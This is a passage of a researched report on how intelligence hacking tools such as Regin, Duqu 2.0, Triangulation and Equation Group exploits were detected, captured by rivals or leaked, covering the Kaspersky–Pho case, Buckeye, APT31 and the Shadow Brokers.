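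The software uploaded the whole archive, including files that matched no signature. According to Kaspersky, the analyst who opened it found malware modules, what appeared to be source code (the readable text that programmers write) and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company kept only individual malware files that its signatures had detected. Some of the malware on the machine was new to the company and included debug versions, which programmers use to find faults.

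The computer's owner was very probably Nghia Hoang Pho. He had been a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, since 2006, and he took classified material home from 2010 until March 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ellicott City Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention Of National Defense Information*. Kaspersky traced the computer's internet address to the Baltimore area, where Pho lived.

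Pho pleaded guilty in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* announced in September 2018 that he had been sentenced to 66 months in prison. CyberScoop reported that prosecutors had sought 96 months. Neither press release mentions Kaspersky or Russia. BuzzFeed News' *An NSA Hacker's Guilty Plea Closes A Chapter In The Kaspersky Saga* notes that the connection to them comes from the *New York Times*, not the court documents.

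### What Russian intelligence may have seen

The most serious allegation is that Russian government hackers used Kaspersky's software to search for the code names of American intelligence programmes. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, attributes this to unnamed current and former officials. They said that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and watched the hackers do it. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products.

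Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. Fortune (2017) reported that the company had found no sign that anyone except the Israelis had hacked it. Kaspersky also suggested that someone unconnected to it could have stolen the files through a backdoor in a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The computer's user had installed the copy on 4 October 2014, apparently after switching off the antivirus. The backdoor was of a type sold in Russian criminal forums, and its control servers were registered under what was presumably a Chinese name.

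Outsiders can't fully check either account. The screenshots remain secret, and the officials spoke anonymously. Kaspersky had deleted the archive and was defending a business that made about 60% of its sales in the United States and Western Europe. Still, it conceded that its software had copied what looked like classified documents to its own systems, an admission that a company inventing a cover story would probably have left out. Whether Russian intelligence got the documents from those systems remains in dispute.

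A search for American code names could have been innocent. The Equation Group's programmers had left names such as GROK and STRAITACID in their malware, so an analyst hunting for the malware might well have searched for them. In a screenshot, this would look much like a search for American secrets. Kaspersky made a similar point about a 2015 signature that an analyst had written to catch unrelated malware, which contained the word "secret". But an analyst's search wouldn't explain the officials' claim that the results went to Russian intelligence systems.

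Kaspersky also argued that colleagues reviewed every signature and outside researchers regularly took its signatures apart, so someone would have noticed one designed to steal secrets. This is a reasonable argument about signatures, but a spy who could already read the company's stored samples would not have needed to write one. The *Times* report acknowledges that Russian hackers could have exploited Kaspersky's access without the company's knowledge.

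### Telemetry, an insider's breach or both?

The tools left the NSA's control when Pho took them home, and Kaspersky was the first outside the agency to notice them, when its antivirus telemetry flagged the files and it collected the archive. Without the antivirus, the files might have stayed unnoticed on his computer, at least until the backdoor arrived. Pho's crime was keeping the material, and prosecutors did not charge him with passing it to anyone. If the officials are right, Russian intelligence also obtained the tools.

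The case also complicates Kaspersky's best-known discovery, because the company published its Equation Group study only five months after the first alert on the home computer. Kaspersky says it had been investigating the group since March 2014, well before that alert. But it kept malware files from the machine, and these may have helped it understand the toolkit, so part of this apparent success for telemetry may depend on an insider's mistake.

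The NSA abandoned some of its work because its tools might have been captured. Its former director Mike Rogers told the court that so many sophisticated tools had sat unprotected on internet-connected devices that the agency had "no choice but to abandon certain important initiatives". In the passage CyberScoop quotes, he attributes this to the loss of control over the tools and doesn't mention a particular thief.

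### What endpoint products collect now

A different brand of antivirus might have uploaded the same archive. Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* reproduces a memo from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. In it, the office acknowledged that all antivirus software has invasive access to customers' data and that most products send information to the vendor's cloud. It objected to Kaspersky in particular because Russian law would require the company to hand over data to Russian intelligence. If Pho had used an American vendor's antivirus, his files would have been within reach of the US government instead.

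Businesses now buy this protection as *endpoint security*, which covers their laptops, desktops and servers and works in much the same way. Kaspersky's product documentation says participating customers send information about detected objects for its analysts to examine. In September 2025, Kaspersky's website described this sharing as voluntary and the data as anonymised. Anonymised data can still reveal a lot about a user. In the 2014 case, the company could work out the user's region, internet provider and likely job.

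Customers can also keep the data to themselves. Kaspersky (2017) advertised a private version of its network that runs in the customer's data centre and sends nothing outside. So whether an unfamiliar tool reaches the vendor depends partly on the customer's product and settings, which a government team could learn before testing an AI company.

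## How investigators at attacked organisations found Regin and later tools

An organisation that suspects an intrusion controls its own machines, so it can examine far more than its antivirus vendor receives. The Belgian phone company Belgacom found the spying platform Regin in 2013 after its email kept failing. In 2015 Kaspersky announced that it had found a state's tools in its own network, and in 2023 it found another set on its employees' iPhones.

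### What forensics adds to telemetry

Forensic investigators start by copying whole disks, the contents of memory and the network's logs. If the intruder later deletes the originals, the investigators still have the copies.

Memory is useful to investigators because even malware that stays encrypted on the disk must decrypt itself there to run. Someone seems to have caught part of Regin this way years before the public heard of it. A component uploaded to VirusTotal on 14 March 2012 contained memory addresses that are filled in only while a program is running. The Intercept took this as a sign that an investigator had copied it from an infected computer's memory.

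Regin kept its plug-ins and data on victims' disks, in archive files that themselves worked like small encrypted disks. Kaspersky's *The Regin Platform* (2014) drew on 24 of these archives from victims around the world. Most used the same key, which was stored in one of Regin's programs. Anyone with that program could therefore read most of the archives, which were unreadable without it.

One archive contained a log of commands that Regin's operators had sent to the equipment controlling a mobile phone network. An antivirus alert would have revealed the malware but not what the operators did with it. The log covered about a month in April and May 2008, mentioned 136 cells of the network and included passwords for some engineers' accounts. The network was in the Middle East, and the operators could have redirected calls or shut it down, according to Dark Reading's *Newly Revealed Cyber Espionage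 Attack 'More Complex' Than Stuxnet, Flame*.

Investigators can also find traces of malware that has been removed. Regin could uninstall its programs, but this left behind the encrypted archive and sometimes a small marker file. Kaspersky used such leftovers to identify victims whose machines the operators had cleaned. It is often harder to establish what the operators stole. Symantec sometimes recovered the malware but no stolen files, because Regin often did not write valuable data to the disk.

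### How Regin was built

Symantec's researchers studied five stages of Regin, but an installer must have come before them. By August 2015 Symantec still hadn't obtained a copy of the installer, which it suspected ran only in memory and never existed as a file.

The first stage was a driver that loaded the second from places where few people look for programs, such as the Windows registry. The second stage loaded the third, which could open the encrypted archives. The last two stages contained the spying tools, which could steal passwords, take screenshots, read email and recover deleted files. Operators chose a different set of plug-ins for each victim, so no single infection contained all of Regin.

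The infected machines also passed messages to one another. In one Middle Eastern country, Kaspersky found that the president's office, a research centre, a bank and an educational network were connected this way. Only one victim passed the traffic on to a command-and-control server, which was in India. If the operators sent their commands to the president's office through the bank, the office's technicians would have seen only connections to a bank in their own country.

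### The mail server at Belgacom

In the summer of 2012, staff at a Belgacom subsidiary complained of trouble receiving emails. The company's technicians found that the mail server was malfunctioning but couldn't determine why. In June 2013 a Windows update made the problem worse. Microsoft couldn't explain the fault either, according to a reconstruction by The Intercept and two newspapers. Belgacom's security team then suspected malware and hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, which found files on the server disguised as Microsoft software.

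Belgacom's head of security dated the discovery to 21 June 2013. That morning, someone in Belgium uploaded to VirusTotal an archive containing Regin's first stage. Sources told The Intercept that this was a Belgacom systems administrator who wanted to know what the malware was. The archive also contained output from forensic tools, including the names of the company's network and a user account. VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies and paying customers, so outsiders could learn from the upload who had been hacked.

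Fox-IT and Belgian military intelligence found that the malware had infected more than 120 systems, including up to 70 personal computers. Then someone discovered that it was also on the large Cisco routers at the core of Belgacom's international network. Belgacom allowed only Cisco's employees to touch the routers, and soon afterwards told Fox-IT to stop investigating and write up its findings. A non-disclosure agreement prevented Fox-IT from warning anyone else.

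In late August, malware began to vanish from Belgacom's machines within minutes. The operators had apparently realised they had been discovered, but investigators had already copied the malware, as The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) recounts. Some investigators doubted that either the operators or Belgacom's clean-up in September had removed all of it.

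The copies didn't prove who had sent the malware, and the other evidence wasn't conclusive either. Belgian police traced the stolen data to rented servers in India, Indonesia, Romania and the Netherlands, but the customers' names were false, and one address in Germany turned out to be a theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought in Britain. Prosecutors also found that three internet addresses used in the operation belonged to a British company, according to a newspaper report relayed in Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*.

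On 20 September 2013, *Der Spiegel* published documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, which showed that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom engineers by sending them to a fake LinkedIn page. GCHQ had gained access by early 2011 and kept it for more than two years. Names in the malware also matched names in Snowden's files. Britain refused to help the Belgian investigation, according to a leaked prosecutor's report described in The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*.

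Sources familiar with the investigation told The Intercept that Regin would probably have stayed at Belgacom for several more years if the mail server hadn't failed. Belgacom's technicians knew about the fault for about a year before anyone looked for malware. Similarly, the errors that an engineer at Neda noticed did not at first lead to the discovery of Stuxnet.

### From a name in 2011 to the reports of 2014

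The Finnish company F-Secure analysed one of Regin's drivers in early 2009, more than four years before Belgacom's discovery, according to Virus Bulletin. The name "Regin" first appeared on VirusTotal on 9 March 2011, and Microsoft added it to its public malware encyclopedia the same day, without a technical description. Sources told The Intercept that an intrusion at the European Parliament may have brought the malware to the companies' attention.

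Kaspersky heard the name Regin in the spring of 2012 from a researcher who couldn't share a sample. Over the following years, other samples turned up on file-checking services, but they had no obvious connection to each other.

Symantec published its report on Regin on 23 November 2014, and Kaspersky and The Intercept published theirs the next day. Of the infections Symantec had confirmed, 28% were in Russia and 24% in Saudi Arabia. Mexico and Ireland had 9% each, while India, Afghanistan, Iran, Belgium, Austria and Pakistan had 5% each, as SC Magazine reported. Nearly half of the infections affected private individuals and small businesses.

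Kaspersky counted 27 victims in 14 countries, but treated an organisation's entire network as one victim. Its list included Fiji and Kiribati, but not Saudi Arabia. Together the two companies named 18 countries, and only six were on both lists. This suggests the lists depended heavily on where each company had customers or contacts, so the percentages are a poor guide to whom Regin's operators most wanted to spy on.

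### Why the security companies waited

Some antivirus products had been blocking parts of Regin since 2009 or 2010, according to Alphr's *Can we trust antivirus companies anymore?*. In *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*, Schneier treats protecting users and publishing discoveries as separate questions. The companies had added detection for Regin but hadn't told the public what they were detecting.

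Kaspersky said in its defence that it had only fragments. Its *APT research is like paleontology* compares the work to finding single bones of an unknown animal, and says that the company processes hundreds of thousands of samples a day. This is convincing for the early years, because Regin's programmers mixed its first stage with unrelated code, so that each copy looked different, and encrypted the other stages. Companies also overlook samples they already have. Schneier (2012), in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware*, quotes F-Secure's Mikko Hypponen admitting that samples of Flame had sat unnoticed in the company's archive since 2010 and 2011.

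The defence is weaker for 2014. By then Symantec had been studying Regin for about a year, and it still considered its understanding of the malware incomplete when it published.

Confidentiality was another reason. Hypponen said customers had asked F-Secure not to discuss malware found on their networks, and Fox-IT had signed a confidentiality agreement with Belgacom. But a company can often describe malware without naming the victim, as Symantec eventually did.

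Fox-IT also gave a less innocent reason for its silence, which was that it "didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations". Other victims of the same malware went unwarned, although the agreement would have kept Fox-IT quiet anyway. I know of no similar admission from an antivirus maker. Kaspersky said that no government or customer had ever asked it to stop detecting a sample, and that it would refuse. A reader asked in reply whether anyone had ever *ordered* it to. The best evidence against a secret deal is that Microsoft, an American company, publicly listed Regin as a severe threat in 2011.

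A commenter under Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014) suspected that companies had kept their detection rules secret so that Regin's developers wouldn't change the malware. Microsoft's public entry is also evidence against this, since the developers could have read it. They may well have, because Symantec found that the first version of Regin was abruptly withdrawn in 2011.

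Competition best explains when the antivirus companies published. Schneier said Symantec went public because it knew someone else was about to. The Intercept's technical staff told Alphr that the antivirus companies had rushed to publish first. Incomplete evidence and confidentiality probably caused most of the delay before the prospect of a news story prompted the companies to publish.

The delay harmed victims, because an organisation whose antivirus removed a file called Regin in 2011 had little reason to suspect a government or to search the rest of its network. Schneier argues that companies should publish what they know as soon as they can, even if the story is incomplete. Early publication can prompt the operators to delete their tools before investigators have copied them, but that justifies waiting weeks or months, not years.

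### Duqu 2.0 inside Kaspersky

In early 2015 a Kaspersky engineer noticed unusual network traffic while using one of the company's servers to test a new product for detecting advanced attacks. WIRED reported that investigators eventually found a couple of dozen infected systems. The intruders had been inside for several months, according to eWeek's *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack*. They were interested in Kaspersky's detection technology and in its research on Regin and the Equation Group. This was very probably the Israeli break-in that officials later described to the *New York Times*.

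Kaspersky called the malware Duqu 2.0 because it shared code with Duqu, the spying malware from 2011. It ran only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it. The intruders accepted this because a driver they kept on a few internet-connected servers let them back into the network. Investigators could destroy the evidence by switching off an infected machine.

The intruders also destroyed evidence. The first victim was probably an employee in a small Asia-Pacific office. Four hours before investigators identified that employee's computer, someone wiped its mailbox and browsing history. Kaspersky had already disconnected important systems from the internet, which may have warned the intruders. It still had backups and logs, including event logs that helped it trace the malware from one computer to the next.

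Kaspersky recovered most of the Duqu 2.0 toolkit. *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) describes a small backdoor, a spying platform of about 18 megabytes, more than 100 plug-ins and several copies of a Windows zero-day. Kaspersky never recovered the exploit that the intruders probably used to gain control of the whole network, but inferred its use because events in the logs matched Microsoft's description of such an attack. It also did not find the email or exploit that first let the intruders in.

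Kaspersky also found infections at about a dozen of its customers, including venues for negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme. The intruders had used different file names and encryption for each attack so that finding one infection wouldn't reveal the others. Kaspersky gave samples to Symantec, which found more infections.

Kaspersky published its findings in June 2015, a day after Microsoft patched the zero-day. It had reported the flaw several weeks before and waited for the patch before publishing. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the attackers had lost a very expensive framework that they had spent years developing, though he gave no figure.

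### Regin returns at Yandex

Regin remained in use after its exposure. Symantec had expected Regin's operators not to start again from scratch, because an equally capable replacement would take too long to build. In June 2019 Reuters reported that hackers had used Regin against the Russian internet company Yandex in October and November 2018. Reuters's anonymous sources said that the hackers worked for Western intelligence agencies and wanted to learn how Yandex verified its users' identities, which could have helped them impersonate users and read their messages.

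The sources said the hackers had access for at least several weeks. Yandex confirmed an attack, but said its security team had caught it very early and stopped it before it did any damage. Yandex called in Kaspersky, and some of the code they found was new to investigators. Neither company published a technical report like those on Duqu 2.0, so outsiders know much less about how Yandex noticed the intrusion or how much of the toolkit it recovered.

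### The iPhones on Kaspersky's Wi-Fi

In early 2023, Kaspersky's monitoring system recorded suspicious connections from several iPhones on the company's separate Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. Kaspersky's *How to catch a wild triangle* describes how staff walked around the office to collect the devices. The victims included managers and researchers. Kaspersky called the campaign Operation Triangulation, and Paganini (2023) reports in *Operation Triangulation* that it had begun by 2019.

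Apple doesn't let owners look inside a running iPhone, so the investigators made backups and searched those. The backups contained only some of each phone's files, but the dates on files and database records were enough to reconstruct roughly what had happened. Vumetric's *Operation Triangulation* (2023) reprints Kaspersky's outline of the attack, in which an iMessage arrived with an attachment containing an exploit, the exploit downloaded further stages, and the malware then deleted the message.

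The investigators now knew how the attack worked, but they didn't have the exploit. Kaspersky's *Dissecting TriangleDB, a Triangulation spyware implant* explains that finding one exploit in an iPhone attack often doesn't lead to the others or to the implant. Kaspersky first tried to intercept the malicious message on a Mac. The attackers infected the phone being watched, but the Mac recorded no message, and Kaspersky never worked out why. The team then set up a server to intercept and decrypt the traffic between infected phones and the attackers' servers.

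After months of work, Kaspersky had the implant and the chain of exploits that installed it. The Stack described a 14-step attack that included an 11,000-line exploit. The attackers used at least four zero-days and an unknown hardware flaw, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023). Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the NSA and said that diplomats had also been targets, but Kaspersky's findings don't prove who was responsible. Kaspersky published its first report in June 2023 and the full chain that December. In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) announced that the Coruna kit contained an updated version of one of the exploits.

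### When a victim recovers the whole tool

The four investigations recovered very different amounts:

| Victim and tool | First sign | Time inside | Recovered | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgacom, Regin | Failing mail server | More than two years | Parts of Regin; no independent study of the routers | November 2014, by others |
| Kaspersky, Duqu 2.0 | Unusual traffic during a product test | Several months | Most of the toolkit, but not how it got in | June 2015 |
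| Yandex, Regin | Not public | At least several weeks | Some new Regin code | No full technical report |
| Kaspersky, Triangulation | Unusual traffic on office Wi-Fi | Possibly since 2019 | Exploit chain and implant | June to December 2023 |

Investigators have the best chance of capturing a tool if they copy it before its operators know they are looking. At Belgacom they did so before the malware deleted itself, but at Kaspersky the intruders wiped the first victim's mailbox before investigators could examine it. Records that the intruder can't reach, such as backups or traffic logs from another machine, also help. A company that had agreed to a government test could start keeping such records before the first exploit arrived.

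The investigators also need access to every affected machine, because the parts of a tool may be spread among them. Fox-IT was able to study Belgacom's routers but didn't have permission. Kaspersky controlled its own network, employed some of the world's best malware analysts and could spend months on a single attack. Few victims have those advantages, so Kaspersky's two cases show what an investigation can achieve but are not typical.

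The exploit that first lets attackers in is usually the hardest part to recover, because they have no reason to leave it behind once the implant works. Investigators therefore didn't find how Regin or Duqu 2.0 had got in, though they recovered much of both. In the Triangulation case, the malware couldn't survive a restart, so the attackers had to resend their exploits to get back into a phone, and by then Kaspersky was watching for them.

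## How rival intelligence services captured tools and reused them

Kaspersky told the public what it had found on its own network and on its employees' iPhones. An intelligence service that catches a foreign tool can examine it just as closely and tell nobody. The owner then keeps using the tool, while the rival blocks it at home, uses it against other targets, or both.

Rival capture differs from forensics in that the rival keeps its discovery secret. It also differs from theft, because the rival copies the tool where its owner uses it rather than where the owner stores it. Two Chinese-linked groups, Buckeye and APT31, attacked with copies of Equation Group tools before the originals became public. Buckeye probably captured what it copied, while APT31 may have captured or stolen it.

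### Why a target can copy the code

Breaking Defense's *Can NSA Stop China Copying Its Cyber Weapons?* (2019) compares a hacking tool to a bomb that leaves its blueprints at the blast site. The code has to run on the target's computer, so encryption hides it only until it runs. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst quoted in the article, recommends tools that encrypt or rewrite themselves, but warns that a defensive system may record them before those protections take effect.

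A rival service can copy a machine's memory and record its network traffic, as forensic investigators do. If the exploit works over the network, the recorded traffic includes the messages that made the target's software fail. Analysts can study how the same software handles those messages, find the flaw, and write their own exploit for it.

Rival services don't need a captured tool's source code to reuse it. Another program translates that code into machine instructions before anyone uses the tool, and the captured file contains those instructions. Analysts can work back from them to readable code, although they lose the comments and the names that the programmers gave to parts of the code. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) rebuilt source code for an Equation Group exploit this way, then changed various details to see which ones the exploit needed.

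A recording misses everything that stays on the attackers' side, including the program that composes and sends the messages and the software that operators use to manage their tools. The implant, however, has to be sent to the target.

### Buckeye's version of an NSA exploit

On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with an exploit tool that Symantec calls Bemstour. An hour later it used Bemstour on an educational institution in Belgium. The tool broke into Windows computers through their network file-sharing service, then installed a variant of DoublePulsar, a small Equation Group implant that loads other software. The Shadow Brokers didn't publish DoublePulsar until April 2017.

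The dates rule out that dump as Buckeye's source. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also had code for newer versions of Windows, which the published version lacked. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program the Equation Group used to manage its exploits and implants, so it had probably obtained only a few of the tools. Symantec thought the technical evidence best supported the explanation that Buckeye rebuilt the tools from recorded traffic. It also considered a break-in at a poorly secured Equation Group server and a leak by an insider.

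Better evidence came from the security company Check Point. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) showed that Bemstour attacked the same flaw, in much the same way, as EternalRomance, an exploit in the Shadow Brokers' dump. When computers share files, their messages carry identification numbers that normally change with each connection. Bemstour had fixed numbers written into it, all within a particular range. It also contained unused pieces of message headers with similar numbers, and unused text that looked like the name of somebody's computer and user account. These leftovers make sense if the programmers were working from a recording of someone else's session, but they would be odd if the programmers had written the program from scratch or had the original.

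Lechtik and Grossman also make a weaker argument. To take over a computer, Bemstour needed a second flaw that revealed where things were in the computer's memory, and Buckeye used its own zero-day. They reason that a group with the actual NSA program wouldn't have needed to find one. But Buckeye's flaw worked on newer versions of Windows than EternalRomance's did, and it made the attack simpler, because Bemstour had to overwrite chosen parts of memory only three times, while EternalRomance had to do so 24 times. A group that had the original program might have made the same improvement.

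What Buckeye rewrote and what it kept are stronger evidence that it captured the code from network traffic. It wrote its own exploit program and did not use FuzzBunch, both of which would have stayed on the Equation Group's computers. The core of its DoublePulsar, which had to cross the network, was mostly Equation Group code. DoublePulsar encrypts the software it receives, but it establishes the key in its first exchange with the operators, so a full recording of the traffic would also contain the key.

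Lechtik told Dark Reading (*Chinese Group Built Advanced Trojan by Reverse Engineering NSA Attack Tool*, 2019) that Buckeye was very unlikely to have found the same flaw by coincidence, though separate groups sometimes do. Coincidence also wouldn't explain the shared implant code. A theft of a few files remains possible, and Lechtik and Grossman concede that they can't prove their account beyond doubt.

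Researchers think the recording most likely came from a Chinese network that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it. Buckeye would have seen the NSA's operators use the exploit to move from one machine to the next. Alternatively, Buckeye may have already broken into someone else's machine and noticed the Americans arriving, without the owner knowing about either of them. The same situation could recur if a government team tested an AI company with foreign intruders already inside.

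Buckeye improved what it had taken, and by September 2016 Bemstour worked on 64-bit computers as well as 32-bit ones. Buckeye's other known tools were last seen in mid-2017, but someone kept using Bemstour against targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec reported the new zero-day to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it on 12 March 2019. Somebody built another version of Bemstour eleven days later. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

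### Jian, a copy with the original's leftovers

Jian is an exploit that gives attackers who already have access to a Windows computer full control of it. APT31 was using it by 2015. According to Itkin and Cohen, who also work at Check Point, it is a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that existed by 2013.

Since two teams can find the same flaw independently, Itkin and Cohen compared details that had nothing to do with the flaw. Both exploits opened a window named "h", gave a print job the number 5, and used the same meaningless pair of Asian characters as the name of a printer driver. Changing these details did not affect whether EpMe worked. The two programs also arranged their data in memory almost identically. One must have come from the other, unless both came from a third program that nobody has found.

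The dates suggest that APT31 did the copying. Jian's oldest part carries a date of October 2014, a year or more after EpMe. But programmers can fake such dates, so mistakes in the code are better evidence. Jian has special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group needed those instructions because EpMe shared code with a second exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers seem to have copied the shared code without knowing what every part was for. They also left in a debugging message that calls the flaw an overflow, which it isn't, though this may be poor English. The Equation Group had also been naming its windows "h" since 2008.

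Buckeye could work from recorded messages because EternalRomance attacks over the network. EpMe runs on the target's own machine, so the Equation Group had to put the program itself there. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual files for both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. One target would normally need only one version, so APT31 either captured EpMe more than once or found both versions in one place.

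That leaves three ways APT31 could have obtained EpMe. It may have captured the tool during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target, captured it on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or stolen it from the Equation Group's own infrastructure. The code doesn't show which of these happened, although APT31's possession of both versions is slight evidence that it stole them from an Equation Group server.

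### How Lockheed Martin's find led to the patch

Microsoft credits the Computer Incident Response Team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, with reporting the flaw. The team found Jian on the network of another organisation in the United States, outside Lockheed's supply chain, a source told The Washington Times (2021). Nobody has publicly named the victim or explained how the team noticed the exploit. A spokesman said that Lockheed had reported more than 100 zero-days to software makers in six years.

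Microsoft released a patch for CVE-2017-0005 on 14 March 2017. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting and mitigating elevation-of-privilege exploit for CVE-2017-0005* (2017) described how the exploit worked, despite APT31's efforts to protect it. APT31 had encrypted the main code, required a password to run it, and prevented it from running on Windows 8.1 or Windows 10, where newer defences would have stopped it and might have exposed it. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31, under the name Zirconium, and didn't mention the NSA.

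The patch also stopped EpMe, because both exploits depended on the same flaw. If the NSA was still using EpMe in 2017, it lost the exploit because another country's hackers were caught with a copy.

### Spying on another service's operation

A service can also capture tools that were not aimed at it or its country. Intelligence agencies use the term *fourth-party collection* for obtaining data from a foreign service's hacking operation. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) divides it into a passive and an active form.

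In the passive form, an agency taps the cables or internet providers that carry traffic between a victim, the command-and-control server and the operators. It can copy stolen documents as they leave the victim's computer, and sometimes the exploits and implants sent to it. If the traffic is encrypted, the agency must break the encryption or get the key from one of the computers involved. Neither the victim nor the operators see anything unusual.

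In the active form, the agency breaks into the command-and-control server, where it can log what the operators do and take any tools they have stored for future attacks. Taking tools from the server is theft rather than rival capture, which involves reading them from intercepted network traffic.

Break-ins sometimes leave traces. Kaspersky obtained a copy of a server disk belonging to a hacking group called NetTraveler and found a backdoor on it. The group had direct access to its own server and didn't need a backdoor, so Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think someone else installed it to watch the group or take the data it had stolen, though they can't say who. They add that the culprit in such cases might be an overzealous security company.

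The clearest evidence of reuse comes from *Is there "fifth party" collection?*, an internal NSA question-and-answer page from the files that Edward Snowden took in 2013. One employee recounts how the NSA, which had almost no access to North Korea, found South Korean implants on North Korean officials' computers and copied the data as it left. Some of those officials worked for North Korea's own hacking programme. The employee also describes another foreign group that had written a zero-day and was using it successfully against a target the NSA was also pursuing. In what the employee calls a "big win", the NSA obtained the zero-day through passive collection and adapted it for its own use.

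This happened at least three years before Buckeye's attack in Hong Kong. In Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec says Buckeye was the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and attacking others with them. Intelligence services had been doing much the same for years without security companies seeing it.

### Why nobody can count the captures

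Outsiders can learn of a silent capture only if the captor uses the tool against someone and someone catches it. The finder must then recognise it as a copy, which usually requires having the original for comparison. In both Chinese cases, the Shadow Brokers supplied the original. Microsoft had Jian in March 2017, a few weeks before EpMe became public, and could hardly have known where it came from. After the Shadow Brokers released EpMe, nearly four years passed before Itkin and Cohen published the match.

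Most captures would fail at least one of these tests. If a service studies a foreign tool only to block it, outsiders have nothing to find. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu admit that they cannot observe passive collection. A service that thoroughly rewrites the code it captures may also escape recognition.

Dark Reading quotes Lechtik as saying that a group that rebuilt a captured tool once has probably done so again, since capturing an exploit takes fewer resources than finding one. He also thinks many countries wouldn't bother, because they would have to monitor their own networks and analyse huge amounts of data in the hope of finding one usable tool. He believes Iran and North Korea mostly rely on tricking people instead. Both points are reasonable, but neither is enough to estimate how often groups reuse captured tools.

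The owner of a tool may not be able to tell that a rival has captured it, since the tool may go on working as before while the rival studies it. In Breaking Defense, Clark advises owners to plan for capture by writing a fix for every flaw that an exploit uses and sharing it with allies when the exploit goes into use, or even earlier. But each ally that installs the fix adds another place where somebody could discover the flaw.

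## How the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools

The Shadow Brokers put NSA tools on the internet for anyone to download, in several batches between August 2016 and April 2017, whereas Buckeye told nobody about the Equation Group tools it had copied. Outsiders still don't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files.

### What the group released

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | Firewall exploits, free to download, and an encrypted file for auction |
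| 31 October 2016 | A list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly hacked |
| 7 or 8 January 2017 | A list of Windows tools for sale, without the tools |
| 12 January 2017 | Some older Windows files |
| 8 April 2017 | The password to the auction file, which held tools for Linux and Unix |
| 14 April 2017 | Windows exploits, the program that ran them, operators' notes and files on banks |

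The August exploits attacked products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, according to Fortune (2016). Both companies make firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an exploit for a firewall can open a way into the whole network. The security company mnemonic writes that the group couldn't get the price it wanted at auction, and in April 2017 it gave the password away, partly in protest at President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield.

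The October list covered servers in 49 countries. Attackers often work from hacked machines like these, called staging servers, so that the victim sees a connection from an uninvolved university or company. Anyone who had kept old network logs could now search them for the listed addresses.

The January list contained no working code, but emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) found that it matched the files released in April down to the version numbers. The NSA could therefore have worked out in January which Windows exploits the group had.

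The release of 14 April did the most damage. It included exploits for versions of Windows from XP to Server 2016, along with FuzzBunch, a program that Buckeye never had. FuzzBunch let other attackers use the exploits without writing their own software to run them. Another program, DanderSpritz, controlled the implants afterwards. FCW's *Shadow Brokers leak trove of NSA hacking tools* (2017) reported that the files also suggested the NSA had got into companies, particularly in the Middle East, that connect banks to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

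FCW described some of the Windows exploits as zero-days, while the security company Rapid7 (2017) said that none of them were. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which largely settles the matter, lists twelve exploits. Nine used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, four of them only a month earlier. Two of the older fixes, from 2008 and 2010, closed flaws that Stuxnet had also used. The other three worked only on versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, so they were zero-days in practice for people still running those versions.

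### How the files left the NSA

The short answer to this question, according to Schneier on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), is "we don't know". The theft probably happened in 2013, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018). FuzzBunch stays on the attackers' side, so nobody could have rebuilt it from recorded traffic, the way Buckeye probably rebuilt its exploit. Somebody must have reached a place where the NSA or its people kept the tools.

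That place may have been a remote computer. In September 2016, people who knew about the US investigation told Reuters that investigators were examining whether an NSA operative had left the tools there by mistake. The August files fit this theory well, since an operator about to attack a firewall might first copy firewall exploits to a staging server. Edward Snowden also assumed that the files came from a server used in attacks, and he read the release as a warning that someone could prove what the United States had done from that server.

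The April files fit this theory less well. It is hard to see why an operator would need tools for several operating systems, notes from past operations and files about banks on one staging server. One possible explanation comes from a later message, in which the group advertised material from newer "Ops Disks", apparently sets of tools prepared for operators. If someone had copied a whole disk to a remote machine, a single mistake could have exposed a lot at once. This theory has the best sources, since they were close to the investigation, but they spoke seven months before anyone outside saw how much the group had.

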